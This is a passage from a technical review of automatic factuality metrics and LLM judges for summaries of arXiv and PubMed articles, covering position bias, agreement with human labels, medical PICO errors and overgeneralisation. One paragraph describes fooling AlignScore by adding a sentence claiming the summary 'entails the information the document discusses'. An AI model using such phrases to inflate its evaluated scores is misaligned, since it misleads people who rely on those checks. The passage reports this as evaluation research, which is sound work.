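The rewording test comes from *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* by Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), who applied it mainly to shorter texts such as news, dialogues and clinical conversations. They first tested how well a small neural network could predict human labels without checking any facts. The network received only simple features of each summary: the word pairs and names it shares with the source, its general similarity to the source, its share of new words and sentences, and how much it shortens the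 text.

This network predicted the labels about as well as QuestEval, SummaC-Conv and UniEval on summaries of documents, and better than they did on summaries of dialogues. It did worse than AlignScore, MiniCheck and a GPT-4 judge. A similar network given the same features also predicted the metrics' own scores moderately to strongly. Ramprasad and Wallace point out that this doesn't prove the metrics use those features, since copied text is often more accurate.

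Godbole and Jia's results, which rest on human labels, make it more plausible that metrics rely on word overlap. All five metrics they tested tended to reject supported claims that shared few word pairs with the source. In summaries, the metrics caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared many word pairs with the source. A sentence copied from a scientific article with one number changed would be a claim of this second kind.

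Ramprasad and Wallace also ran the test that the long-document study lacks, comparing the metrics' scores for summaries with known errors before and after people corrected the errors with minimal edits. Scores from MiniCheck, AlignScore and the GPT-4 judge rose the most. Scores from SummaC-Conv and UniEval rose less, and QuestEval's average score did not change.

A metric can pass any rewording test and still detect no errors, as a program that gave every summary 0.7 would. UniEval looked robust on long documents, but on short texts its scores changed more after harmless edits than after corrections. AlignScore looked unreliable on long documents, yet its scores responded well to corrections, and it ranked LongSciVerify's summaries about as well as GPT-4o did.

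A metric that responds to corrections can still be fooled. Ramprasad and Wallace took a claim about the release of the PlayStation 4 and added a sentence saying that the summary "entails the information the document discusses". AlignScore's score rose from 0.33 to 0.76. They chose this example for its large effect, but across their data, such phrases typically raised the scores of the vulnerable metrics by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as real corrections did.

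A metric's score should stay the same when only a summary's wording changes and fall when its meaning changes. *SLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for summaries of computer incident logs, tests for both in language models that compare a summary with a reference. Rephrased versions scored 0.99 on average and versions with altered meaning scored 0.17, even though the altered versions shared more words with the originals.

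*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write a correct paraphrase of an answer and four versions with progressively more errors, then tested whether metrics ranked the five in the right order. Scores from a metric that split answers into separate claims tracked the decline better than scores from language models that judged each answer directly. Both studies compare short texts with a reference, so they don't test whether a metric can find the evidence in an article of several thousand words.

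## Language models that read the whole article as judges

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to decide whether a source supports a summary or a claim. Most current models can take in most papers without truncation. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, accepts 128,000 tokens, and an average arXiv article takes up about 5% of that. Some papers are still too long for small models. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of reviewers' claims about scientific papers, leaves out nine papers that were too long for Qwen2.5-7B. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that prompts can also exceed a model's limit when they combine long texts with reference answers and scoring instructions.

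A judge with the whole article in its prompt may still not use the right parts of it. To check the sentence "Metformin lowered blood glucose without changing blood pressure," the judge has to find and combine two results that may be pages apart. To reject a claim, it has to check the whole article, as LongEval's annotators did.

### One prompt or one per claim

In the simplest design, the prompt contains the article and the complete summary, and the judge returns one verdict for the summary or one for each sentence. This takes about 7,000 input tokens for an average arXiv article. Alternatively, a program splits the summary into claims and the judge checks each in a separate prompt. If every prompt includes the whole article, 20 claims require 20 × 6,515 = 130,300 tokens, nearly 20 times as many. Providers often charge less for text repeated across prompts, which narrows the gap in price.

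Judges can be more accurate when they check each fact in a separate prompt. *DocScope* tested judges on whether a model's response supports facts that people had taken from a document. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.88 when it judged one fact at a time, and 0.83 when it judged facts in batches. Batching lowered the cost from 0.21 to 0.15 cents per question. The researchers suspect that facts in the same prompt interfere with one another.

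Giving the judge only retrieved passages, or one section at a time, takes less compute than repeating the whole article, but it brings back the risk of missing evidence. The judge also needs the complete paper to confirm claims about what the paper leaves out, such as one of the example claims in *Peerify*, that a paper lacks a comparison with a certain method.

### GPT-4o on arXiv and PubMed summaries

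*On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) compared these designs on eight labelled collections. The arXiv collection has 146 of Koh and colleagues' summaries, and the PubMed collection has LongEval's 40 machine-written summaries. The other six are ChemSumm, two sets of news summaries, and one set each for government reports, stories and meetings.

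GPT-4o judged each summary sentence against either the whole source or one section at a time. When it judged section by section, the researchers kept the most favourable verdict for each sentence. They then averaged over the sentences. They tested Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the small fine-tuned model from Zhong and Litman's comparison, in a similar way. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Source text in each check | PubMed | arXiv | ChemSumm | Average of all eight |
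| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | whole source | 80.1 | 57.6 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | one section | 76.0 | 55.6 | 60.6 | 63.3 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | fixed-length chunk | 79.7 | 50.0 | 50.9 | 59.6 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | one section | 84.8 | 62.3 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

GPT-4o did slightly better when given the whole article, but the small model did best on both PubMed and arXiv when given complete sections. Splitting articles at section boundaries instead of after a fixed number of tokens raised the small model's average by 3.7 points.

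The arXiv results are much worse than the PubMed ones, although the arXiv articles are less than 50% longer. The cut-off between consistent and inconsistent summaries may be part of the reason. A score of exactly 50.0 is typical of a metric that gives every summary the same verdict. If a summary passes when at least half of its sentences do, one with a single faulty sentence out of six will pass, but the arXiv labels count it as inconsistent. Zhong and Litman avoided this problem by using AUC, and GPT-4o reached 0.68 on the same collection.

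The sample is also small. If about 27 of the 146 arXiv summaries are inconsistent, as the class sizes in Zhong and Litman's test suggest, balanced accuracy has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so GPT-4o's score of 57.6 is less than two standard errors above chance.

### Does the order of the sections matter?

A judge's verdict should not change when the same content moves to a different part of the article. To test this, Wan and colleagues ranked the sections or documents in each source by similarity to the summary. They then rearranged the source so that the most similar part came first, in the middle or last, and ran GPT-4o again. DiverseSumm, in the table, is a set of summaries of conflicting news reports. It is a different collection from DiverSumm.

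| Collection | Original order | Most similar part first | In the middle | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PubMed | 80.1 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
| arXiv | 57.6 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 57.0 |
| ChemSumm | 63.4 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 59.7 |
| MultiNews | 52.2 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| DiverseSumm | 57.4 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| Average | 62.1 | 63.3 | 61.7 | 63.1 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o uses text in the middle less well, because the middle position had the largest average change in accuracy from the original order. But that measure counts increases as well as decreases, and accuracy rose on PubMed and MultiNews. On average, the middle position scored only 1.6 points below the first.

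On PubMed, every rearrangement improved the result, although scrambling an article should make it harder to follow. With 40 summaries, one changed verdict moves balanced accuracy by about 2.5 points, so the whole range on PubMed is equivalent to two or three changed verdicts. GPT-4o can also give different answers to the same prompt, so a repeat run in the original order would show how much of the variation is unrelated to position.

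### Less faithful to the middle of the source

The evidence for a position effect is stronger in the summaries that language models write. Wan and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two Llama models and two Mixtral models summarise 100 arXiv articles and 100 PubMed articles, each with five sections, as well as several sets of multiple documents.

If a summary has five correct sentences, each based on a different section, any single section supports only 20% of it. To measure faithfulness to each section, Wan and colleagues therefore scored every sentence against all five sections with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and credited it to the section with the highest score. A section's faithfulness is the average score of the sentences credited to it. On arXiv and PubMed, most models showed a U-shaped curve, with summaries less faithful to the middle sections than to the beginning and end. The Mixtral models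 mainly favoured the beginning, most clearly on arXiv.

A weakness of this method is that it must assign even made-up sentences to a section. Suppose that, over many summaries, 100 supported sentences come from the introduction and 40 from a middle section, and ten unsupported sentences are assigned to each by chance. The introduction then scores 100/110, or 91%, and the middle section 40/50, or 80%, even though both received the same number of errors. Models tend to take less material from the middle, so this could explain some of the dip.

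The results for scientific articles were different in a second experiment. Wan and colleagues rearranged the sections before GPT-4o summarized them, this time ranking the sections by similarity to the reference summary. Average faithfulness was highest on both arXiv (92.2) and PubMed (93.4) when the most important section was in the middle, compared with 91.3 on each in the original order. Position mattered far more on SummHay, where the input is 100 documents totaling about 88,000 words. Faithfulness there was 62.7 with the most important documents first and 84.6 with them last.

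### Which remedies helped

Wan and colleagues tried to reduce the dip by telling GPT-4o to focus on the beginning, middle or end when writing its summaries. This helped somewhat, but not always in the part it was told to focus on. On arXiv, the instruction to focus on the middle raised faithfulness there, but on PubMed, the instruction to focus on the beginning worked best for the middle.

More elaborate methods made the summaries less faithful overall. One method summarised each section separately and merged the results. Another updated a running summary section by section, and the result tended to be faithful only to the first or last section. A third had the model summarise the article with its sections in every possible order, then combine the summaries. These methods may have done worse because each extra round of rewriting can introduce errors.

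Wan and colleagues recommend that the judge check the summary against each section separately and keep the highest score. The order of the sections then can't affect the result, and GPT-4o's average accuracy falls by only 0.8 points. The drop is larger for scientific articles, at 2.0 points on arXiv and 4.1 on PubMed. This method can also give the wrong result when a discussion section quotes another study's result, as in LongSciVerify's 98% example.

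Newer models seem to need these remedies less. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the one document that answers a question at five different positions among 20 documents. An earlier study had found that GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped by more than 20 points when the relevant document was in the middle. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 2.1 points across the positions, and even Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, varied by 6.8. Models that reason at length before answering varied even less. With 500 questions, a 2-point range could be due to chance. However, answering a question from one document is easier than confirming that no part of an article supports a claim.

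A judge that compares two summaries faces another order effect. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models choose the better of two summaries of science news from the *Guardian*. Swapping the summaries reversed the verdict for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Judges mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Allowing a verdict of "equal" and asking judges to reflect on each criterion reduced the disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Verdicts on factual consistency alone may be more stable, because the summaries in this study were similar in length and quality and the judges compared them overall. Scoring each summary separately avoids this order effect.

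### Judges of 2025 and 2026 against human labels

No published test appears to compare a leading 2026 model's judgments with human labels on summaries of full arXiv or PubMed articles. The closest tests on these sources use smaller or older models.

*FActBench* (Afzal, Vladika and Matthes, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to split summaries of PubMed articles into single facts and check each one against the article. GPT-4o mini then checked any unsupported fact against Wikipedia, so the final score doesn't measure only consistency with the article. On a sample of 20 summaries, GPT-4o mini accepted 96.9% of the facts, while annotators with medical backgrounds gave the summaries an average of 84.0 out of 100 for correctness. The Wikipedia check explains little of this gap, since in the main experiment it raised the score by less than two points for five of the six summarisers.

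Accepting a fact only if an entailment model also supported it lowered the figure to 83.5. Afzal and colleagues recommend this combination because the result is so close to the human average. But requiring a second approval always lowers a score, and two averages can match even if the judge and the annotators disagree about which summaries are bad. The averages also measure different things, since one is a rating out of 100 and the other is a share of correct facts.

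In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang and colleagues also compare their five judges with the human labels in DiverSumm. The average of Qwen3-32B's sentence verdicts had a Pearson correlation of 0.41 with the human labels, as did that of Qwen3-4B, a model one-eighth the size. In the hand-checked samples from all four collections, Qwen3-32B was wrong on 10% to 14% of sentences.

Good labels for summaries by newer models are hard to get. For *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected labels for summaries that models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote of 25 PubMed articles, and of texts from five other sources. Crowd workers judged each sentence after reading a language model's arguments for and against it. Agreement between workers (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.46 for PubMed, the lowest of the six sources, and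 0.64 for government reports, which are generally longer. The labelling procedure was the same, so the lower agreement on PubMed is more likely due to subject matter than length, though a difference in how common errors were could also contribute. A language model judge may agree with these labels partly because a language model's arguments influenced the workers.

The tests of 2026 models cover narrower tasks. The table gives results from *DocScope* for judges that checked facts against a model's response.

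| Judge | Kappa with human labels | Cost per question, in cents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.79 | 3.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.78 | 3.15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 1.61 |

These values are high, given that the human annotators' own alpha was 0.61. But the judge received only the response and a list of facts from one page, not the long document. The test therefore covers the comparison of two short texts, which is the last step in checking a summary, but not the search for evidence.

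*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) reports a similarly good result on medical text. Two doctors labelled 129 facts for correctness, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-5.4-mini reached a macro-F1 of 0.84. Macro-F1 averages the F1 score over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. This score was the best among several models and settings, so it is probably somewhat too high.

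Judges and people agreed less where people had to consult longer sources. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), two annotators read meeting transcripts and labelled 216 facts from summaries. The judge agreed with each annotator (kappa 0.62 and 0.57) less than the annotators agreed with each other. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers checked claims in AI-written answers against the sources those answers cited. The researchers and the judge agreed on whether the sources fully supported a claim in only 69% of cases. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge had accepted a claim that the researchers rejected.

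### The choice of judge

Two competent judges can give very different scores to the same texts. In *MedConclusion*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had models write the conclusion of a biomedical abstract from its other sections, then had judge models score how well it avoided contradicting the original conclusion. GPT-5.4's conclusions scored 84.6 out of 100 with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge and 97.5 with Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 ranked first with both judges, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, whose scores were close, swapped places. The study had no human labels to show which judge was more accurate. The judges also compared each generated conclusion only with the original one, so a statement supported by the rest of the abstract could still lose points.

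A score such as "97% consistent" therefore means little without the name of the judge, and scores from different judges aren't comparable. Even a judge that agrees with human labels on one sample may agree less on new texts. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) adjusted its prompt until DeepSeek V4 Pro's verdicts matched a sample of human labels more closely. DeepSeek's weighted kappa then fell from 0.56 on that sample to 0.35 on 108 new examples, while Kimi's was 0.71 on both.

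A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which people rated the summaries. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with both groups of SummEval raters on the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's correlations were between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts and at most 0.07 with the crowd workers.

A judge's score may also omit information contained in the model's internal activations. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict expert ratings from the activations of two judges. For consistency, this raised agreement with the experts from an alpha of 0.53 to 0.69 for Qwen 3.5, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.56 for Gemma 3. The texts were again SummEval's news summaries, so the result is weak evidence about scientific articles.

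### From good verdicts on claims to poor rankings of summaries

Suppose a judge correctly classifies 95% of both supported and unsupported claims, and its errors are independent. It checks summaries of 20 claims each. Half of the summaries contain one unsupported claim and the rest contain none.

In a clean summary, the judge wrongly flags an average of 20 × 0.05 = 1 claim. In a flawed one, it flags an average of 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 correct claims and catches the real error 95% of the time, for an average total of 1.9 flags. The table shows how the flags are distributed.

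| Claims flagged | Clean summaries | Summaries with one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 36% | 2% |
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 19% | 37% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 24% |

If one flag is enough to reject a summary, the judge rejects 98% of the flawed summaries but also 64% of the clean ones, for a balanced accuracy of 67%. Ranking the summaries by the number of flags gives an AUC of 0.74. Having exactly one flag doesn't help distinguish flawed summaries from clean ones, because it is equally common in both groups. If the judge is right on 90% of claims, AUC falls to about 0.66, and even at 99% it is only 0.91.

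Kappa can hide this problem if many of the test claims are unsupported. This judge's kappa would be 0.90 on a balanced set of claims, but it is 0.47 in the example, where only one claim in 40 is unsupported. The meeting study used a balanced sample because about 79% of all facts had passed the judge, so an annotator who accepted everything would have agreed with it about 79% of the time.

A real judge may do better than the example if it reports its confidence, since a clear contradiction can then count for more than a doubtful detail. It may do worse if it misreads an article's notation and flags several correct claims as errors.

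Comparing summarisation programs is easier than ranking individual summaries, but it takes a large sample. If 30% of one program's summaries and 10% of another's contain an error, the judge flags an average of 0.18 more claims per summary for the worse program. That difference is only 1.2 standard errors with 100 summaries from each program, but 3.9 with 1,000 from each.

The same judge can still save an expert a lot of work. It flags an average of 1.45 claims per summary, so an expert who checks only those skips more than 90% of the claims and could catch 95% of the errors.

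### Has the gap closed?

GPT-4o, unlike the passage-based metrics, agreed with people about equally well on LongSciVerify and LongEval. This is the best evidence that strong judges have closed much of the old gap. GPT-4o is now two years old, and current models are far more capable and less affected by where the evidence appears in the article.

Some of the judges' apparent mistakes are mistakes in the labels. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes a procedure in which people re-examine every case where a model disagrees with the existing label, because fixed labels alone can understate what models detect. Zhang and colleagues looked at DiverSumm summaries that people had accepted and checked ten sentences that all five of their judges had flagged. Five of the ten contained real errors.

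However, the summaries in the old collections are easier to judge than new ones. LongEval's summaries contain so many unsupported clauses that a judge could rank them accurately despite some false alarms. Summaries from current models contain few errors, as in the example above, and the errors may be subtler. *UniSumEval* (2024) found that automatic checking was harder on summaries from recent language models than on those from older systems. The leniency seen with cited research answers and PubMed facts would do the most harm with these newer summaries.

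The gap has probably narrowed considerably for the old summaries, but it hasn't been measured for summaries by current models. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for errors in long summaries, covers novels. Running a 2026 judge on LongSciVerify, LongEval's machine-written summaries and the 146 arXiv summaries would take 276 prompts with about 1.2 million words of article text, which would cost little. This would show how much the gap has narrowed for the old summaries, provided the judge wasn't trained on the published labels. Testing the judge on summaries by current models would first require experts to label those summaries using the full articles.

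## Biomedical summaries: errors that change a medical conclusion

The clinicians who labelled LongSciVerify's PubMed summaries could mark a sentence only as entailed or not entailed. Medical readers usually also need to know what is wrong with a sentence. They describe a clinical trial by its population (who took part), intervention (the treatment under test), comparator (what the other group received) and outcome (what the researchers measured), known as PICO. A summary can misreport any of these, as well as whether the treatment helped, how certain that is, and which patients the result applies to.

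Suppose the metformin trial had a placebo group and its article concludes: "In adults with type 2 diabetes, six months of metformin lowered blood glucose more than placebo did, and probably made little difference to blood pressure." A summary could go wrong in these ways:

| What goes wrong | Summary sentence | How it differs from the article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population | Six months of metformin lowered adults' blood glucose more than placebo did. | It omits that the adults had diabetes. |
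| Intervention | In adults with type 2 diabetes, six months of treatment lowered blood glucose more than placebo did. | It doesn't name the drug. |
| Comparator | In adults with type 2 diabetes, blood glucose fell during six months of metformin. | Readers can't tell whether it would have fallen anyway. |
| Outcome | In adults with type 2 diabetes, metformin worked better than placebo. | Readers may assume it prevented heart attacks or deaths. |
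| Direction | In adults with type 2 diabetes, metformin raised blood glucose. | It contradicts the article. |
| Certainty | In adults with type 2 diabetes, metformin does not affect blood pressure. | It drops "probably" and turns a small difference into none. |
| Scope | Metformin lowers blood glucose. | It extends the result to everyone. |

Only the direction error directly contradicts the article. The sentences that omit the diagnosis, drug or comparator are arguably consistent with it, because leaving out a detail doesn't make a true statement false. The certainty and scope errors go beyond the article, but only by a missing "probably" or a change of tense, which a labeller can easily overlook.

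### Rating each part of a trial

In *FactPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) had medical students rate these parts separately. They took 115 abstracts of randomised trials from PubMed, averaging 344 tokens, and had three language models rewrite each one for lay readers. Two fifth-year students rated the 345 summaries between them, including 75 that both rated. They gave each PICO element a 4 if the summary described it accurately, 3 if the description was vague or slightly wrong, 2 if it was seriously wrong or lacked critical details, and 1 if the element was missing. The students rated the reported results on a similar scale, marked any information the model had added, and explained their ratings in writing.

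The medical students agreed least on how accurately a summary reported the results, with a kappa of 0.47. This study's version of kappa assumes that two people choosing among four ratings agree 25% of the time by chance, so the students gave the same rating in about 60% of cases (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.47), even though the source was only a short abstract.

| | Alpaca | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
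| Average rating, 1 to 4 | 3.53 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| Reading level compared with the abstract, in US school grades | 0.6 harder | 2.9 easier | 2.9 easier |
| ROUGE-L with the abstract | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Summaries with a non-factual addition | 7% | 31% | 38% |

Alpaca was the weakest of the three models at writing, but it got the best ratings because it mostly deleted text and copied the rest. It did not make the abstracts easier to read, which was the goal.

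Many of the errors were omissions. In one trial, participants received either general advice on healthy eating or personalised advice, which included a genetic test for some of them. GPT-4's summary left out the general advice and concluded that knowing about a risk gene "didn't make people eat healthier". Without the comparator, a reader can't tell what the trial found. Llama-2's summary stated that the drug raloxifene can help prevent diabetes from weakening bones, but according to the abstract, the study only aimed to find out whether it does so in rats.

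The labels for added information don't depend only on whether it is true. For example, one GPT-4 summary suggested that a morphine injection might help "granny or grandpa" with osteoarthritis. A student marked this as non-factual and called it bad advice, but conceded that it was "technically true".

Joseph and colleagues then compared several metrics with the ratings. The table gives Kendall's tau. In the row "GPT-4 with extraction", GPT-4 lists the PICO elements and results in both texts before rating them.

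| Metric | Population | Comparator | Results | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlignScore | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.242 | 0.244 |
| QuestEval | 0.226 | 0.177 | 0.221 | 0.290 |
| Mistral 7B as judge | −0.011 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.265 | 0.341 | 0.405 | 0.475 |
| GPT-4 with extraction | 0.270 | 0.387 | 0.372 | 0.474 |

AlignScore's tau was 0.55 on LongSciVerify's PubMed summaries, whose sources are full articles. Here tau is less than half as high, even though the average source fits into a single AlignScore chunk, so document length can't be the reason. The ratings are a more likely explanation. A summary that never mentions the comparator gets a 1 for it, but AlignScore checks only the sentences in the summary. A correct explanation of a medical term lowers AlignScore's score because the abstract doesn't contain that explanation, but it doesn't affect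 the PICO ratings. The low correlation therefore suggests that the students rated more than consistency, and is only weak evidence that AlignScore measures consistency poorly.

Some of AlignScore's 0.244 may also come from detecting Alpaca's copying. AlignScore's average scores rank the three models in the same order as the students did, and two-thirds of all pairs contain summaries from different models.

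Extracting the elements before rating them improved the ratings of the comparator, slightly worsened those of the results, and made no difference overall, although Joseph and colleagues conclude that it helps. They also noticed that GPT-4 without extraction often gave high ratings to summaries with factual errors.

### Direction and certainty in systematic reviews

A systematic review combines the available studies on a medical question, and those studies may disagree. Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, studied programs that try to write a review's conclusion from the abstracts of the studies it cites. The reviews came from Cochrane, whose systematic reviews often inform clinical decisions. Two annotators with undergraduate training in biomedicine compared 597 conclusions by six programs with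 the reviewers' own. They recorded whether the population, intervention and outcome matched, and noted the direction of the effect and the strength of the claim in each text.

Cohen's kappa was 0.78 for the direction in the generated conclusions, so people can judge direction reliably. It was only 0.33 for whether the populations matched and 0.24 for whether the outcomes matched, mostly because the annotators disagreed about what counted as a partial match.

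None of the seven metrics in the study could detect the direction of an effect. Their correlations with agreement on direction were between −0.06 and 0.04, and with 597 summaries the standard error is about 0.04. ROUGE's was 0.007. Even Delta-EI, a metric designed to compare effect directions, reached only −0.06. (The negative sign is right for Delta-EI, where lower scores mean closer agreement.)

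The one clear success was PIO-Overlap, which Wang and colleagues proposed themselves. A trained tagger marks the phrases that describe the population, intervention and outcome in both texts. If T is the set of these phrases in the reviewers' conclusion and G the set in the generated one, then

PIO-Overlap = |T ∩ G| / |T|

PIO-Overlap had a correlation of 0.36 with the annotators' ratings of population, intervention and outcome, but only 0.03 with direction of effect. For example, a summary with the false claim that metformin raised blood glucose in adults with type 2 diabetes would get full marks for all three elements.

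Counting shared words fails here partly because the programs reuse stock phrases from the conclusions they were trained on, such as "there is insufficient evidence to support the use". Some seven-word phrases appeared in up to 70% of generated conclusions, far more often than in human-written ones. Such a phrase expresses a direction and a level of certainty, and it can match many references word for word whatever the studies found.

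Wang and colleagues also report that metrics sometimes ranked the programs in roughly the reverse of the order people did. The published ranks give a Spearman correlation of −0.66 between ROUGE and the annotators' PIO ranking. But with six programs, a correlation at least that far from zero occurs by chance about 18% of the time. The near-zero correlations for individual summaries are much stronger evidence against the metrics.

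All of these metrics compare a summary with the reviewers' conclusion, so the study didn't test metrics that check a summary against its source. *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025) included checks against the study abstracts. GPT-4's factuality scores correlated with human scores at 0.55, while several dedicated factuality metrics correlated only weakly.

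### Doctors' labels for checking a judge

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* also uses Cochrane conclusions, but it splits AI-written answers into single facts and sorts these into three classes: supported by the review, contradicted by it, or neither. AI agents wrote the answers from evidence they found on the web, so this is not summarisation of one article. The scoring rule is still useful for summaries because it treats a contradiction as worse than a lack of support:

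Precision = (share of facts supported) × (1 − share of facts contradicted)

If six of ten facts are supported and the other four are absent from the review, the score is 0.6. If two of those four instead contradict the review, the score falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

Before using GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the researchers compared its labels with those of the two doctors. The doctors labelled 129 facts for precision and another 119 for coverage, meaning whether an answer contains each fact of the reviewers' conclusion. They needed about six minutes per fact. The table shows how often each pair of labellers agreed, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

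| Pair | Precision labels | Coverage labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor A and doctor B | 69% (0.52) | 83% (0.66) |
| Doctor A and the judge | 71% (0.53) | 89% (0.75) |
| Doctor B and the judge | 68% (0.50) | 82% (0.64) |

The judge agreed with each doctor about as well as the doctors agreed with each other. That is a sensible standard for replacing an annotator, but the doctors differed on almost a third of the precision labels. Only 19 of the 129 facts contradicted the review. If the judge caught 80% of contradictions, an estimate from 19 cases would have a standard error of 9 percentage points, so the test provides little evidence of how well the judge catches the errors that matter most to a patient.

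Depending on the system, 45% to 84% of the agents' conclusions contained at least one fact that the judge marked as contradicting the review. Typical errors were reversing treatment effects, misdescribing the quality of evidence and drawing overly broad conclusions. In 18 of 20 agent logs that were read closely, the agent made errors in combining its evidence, such as overstating results described in a source as "very uncertain".

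### Findings stretched beyond the patients studied

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) also study overly broad conclusions in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models. Of these, 4,300 summarise 200 abstracts, half of which came from medical journals, and 600 summarise 100 full medical articles. They code a conclusion as "generalised" if it states a result in the present tense, makes a claim about a whole category without any quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), or recommends an action. They always compare the summary with the original text, whether or not the original's own claims were justified.

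When the models summarised full articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 6.7 times as high in their summaries as in the articles (95% interval 4.2 to 10.7), and 4.9 times as high as in summaries of the same articles that medical experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch* (3.1 to 7.7). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure.

When an outcome is common, an odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of the percentages. For abstracts, Llama 3.3 had an odds ratio of 39 for generalised conclusions, which Peters and Chin-Yee describe as 39 times. Generalised conclusions appeared in 20% of the medical abstracts and in 76% to 93% of Llama 3.3's summaries, depending on the prompt. This is still a large increase, of about four to five times.

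Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the overall odds of these errors. On medical abstracts, the share of DeepSeek's summaries with such errors rose from 46% with a simple prompt to 87% with the accuracy prompt, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31% to 24%. Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 0 instead of 0.7 lowered the odds by 76%. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

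The headline figures mostly measure changes of tense. The paper breaks down the changes by type for the four older models. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense, for example 41 of 200 for GPT-4 Turbo with the simple prompt. The counts match because category claims are in the present tense by definition and recommendations nearly always are.

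The count is therefore both too strict and too lenient as a measure of medical harm. It would include "In adults with type 2 diabetes, six months of metformin lowers blood glucose more than placebo" as an overgeneralisation, although that sentence keeps every important detail, but would leave out "Metformin lowered blood glucose", which doesn't say who the patients were.

Some of the errors are serious. One abstract concluded that two specific weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood glucose better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It omitted the doses, the time limit and the comparison with placebo, and added a claim about safety, which the abstract's conclusion did not mention.

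Peters and Chin-Yee did not test any factuality metrics on these summaries. FactCC would probably miss such changes, because none of the rules that generated its training errors alters a tense or deletes a qualifier. The changes would hardly affect the score of a metric based on word overlap either.

### Correct explanations that the source does not contain

To be understandable, summaries for patients often have to define terms or give background that the source article leaves out. For example, a patient may need to know that metformin reduces the glucose the liver releases. If the article doesn't include this correct explanation, a metric that checks the summary only against the article will mark it as an error.

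In *PlainQAFact*, You and Guo (2025) measured how often plain-language summaries contain information that is not in the abstract. They took 200 summaries that researchers had written of their own work, mostly Cochrane reviews, and had annotators with biomedical degrees compare all 2,740 sentences with the abstracts. The annotators classed 44% of the sentences as explanations rather than simplifications of the abstract. They found no matching content in the abstract for 796 sentences, or 29% of all sentences. If all the summaries are correct, as You and Guo assume, a perfect metric that checked each sentence only against the abstract and averaged the results would give the summaries a mean score of about 0.71.

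Some of these additions are not textbook knowledge. Of the 1,213 explanations, 82 are definitions, 533 are background, and 512 describe methods or results. Details of a study's methods are more likely to come from the full review than from general medical knowledge. Checking these summaries against the full text would probably show that it supports many of the apparent additions.

The PlainQAFact metric handles the two kinds of sentence differently:

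1. A classifier labels each summary sentence as a simplification or an explanation.
2. The program picks key phrases from the summary as answers, writes a question for each, and discards questions that the summary itself can't answer.
3. For simplifications, it looks for the answers in the abstract. For explanations, it also searches medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work.
4. It scores how well the answers match.

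With average scores s for the nₛ simplifications and e for the nₑ explanations, the result is

PlainQAFact = (s · nₛ + e · nₑ) / (nₛ + nₑ)

For a summary with six simplifications averaging 0.9 and four explanations averaging 0.7, the score is 0.82.

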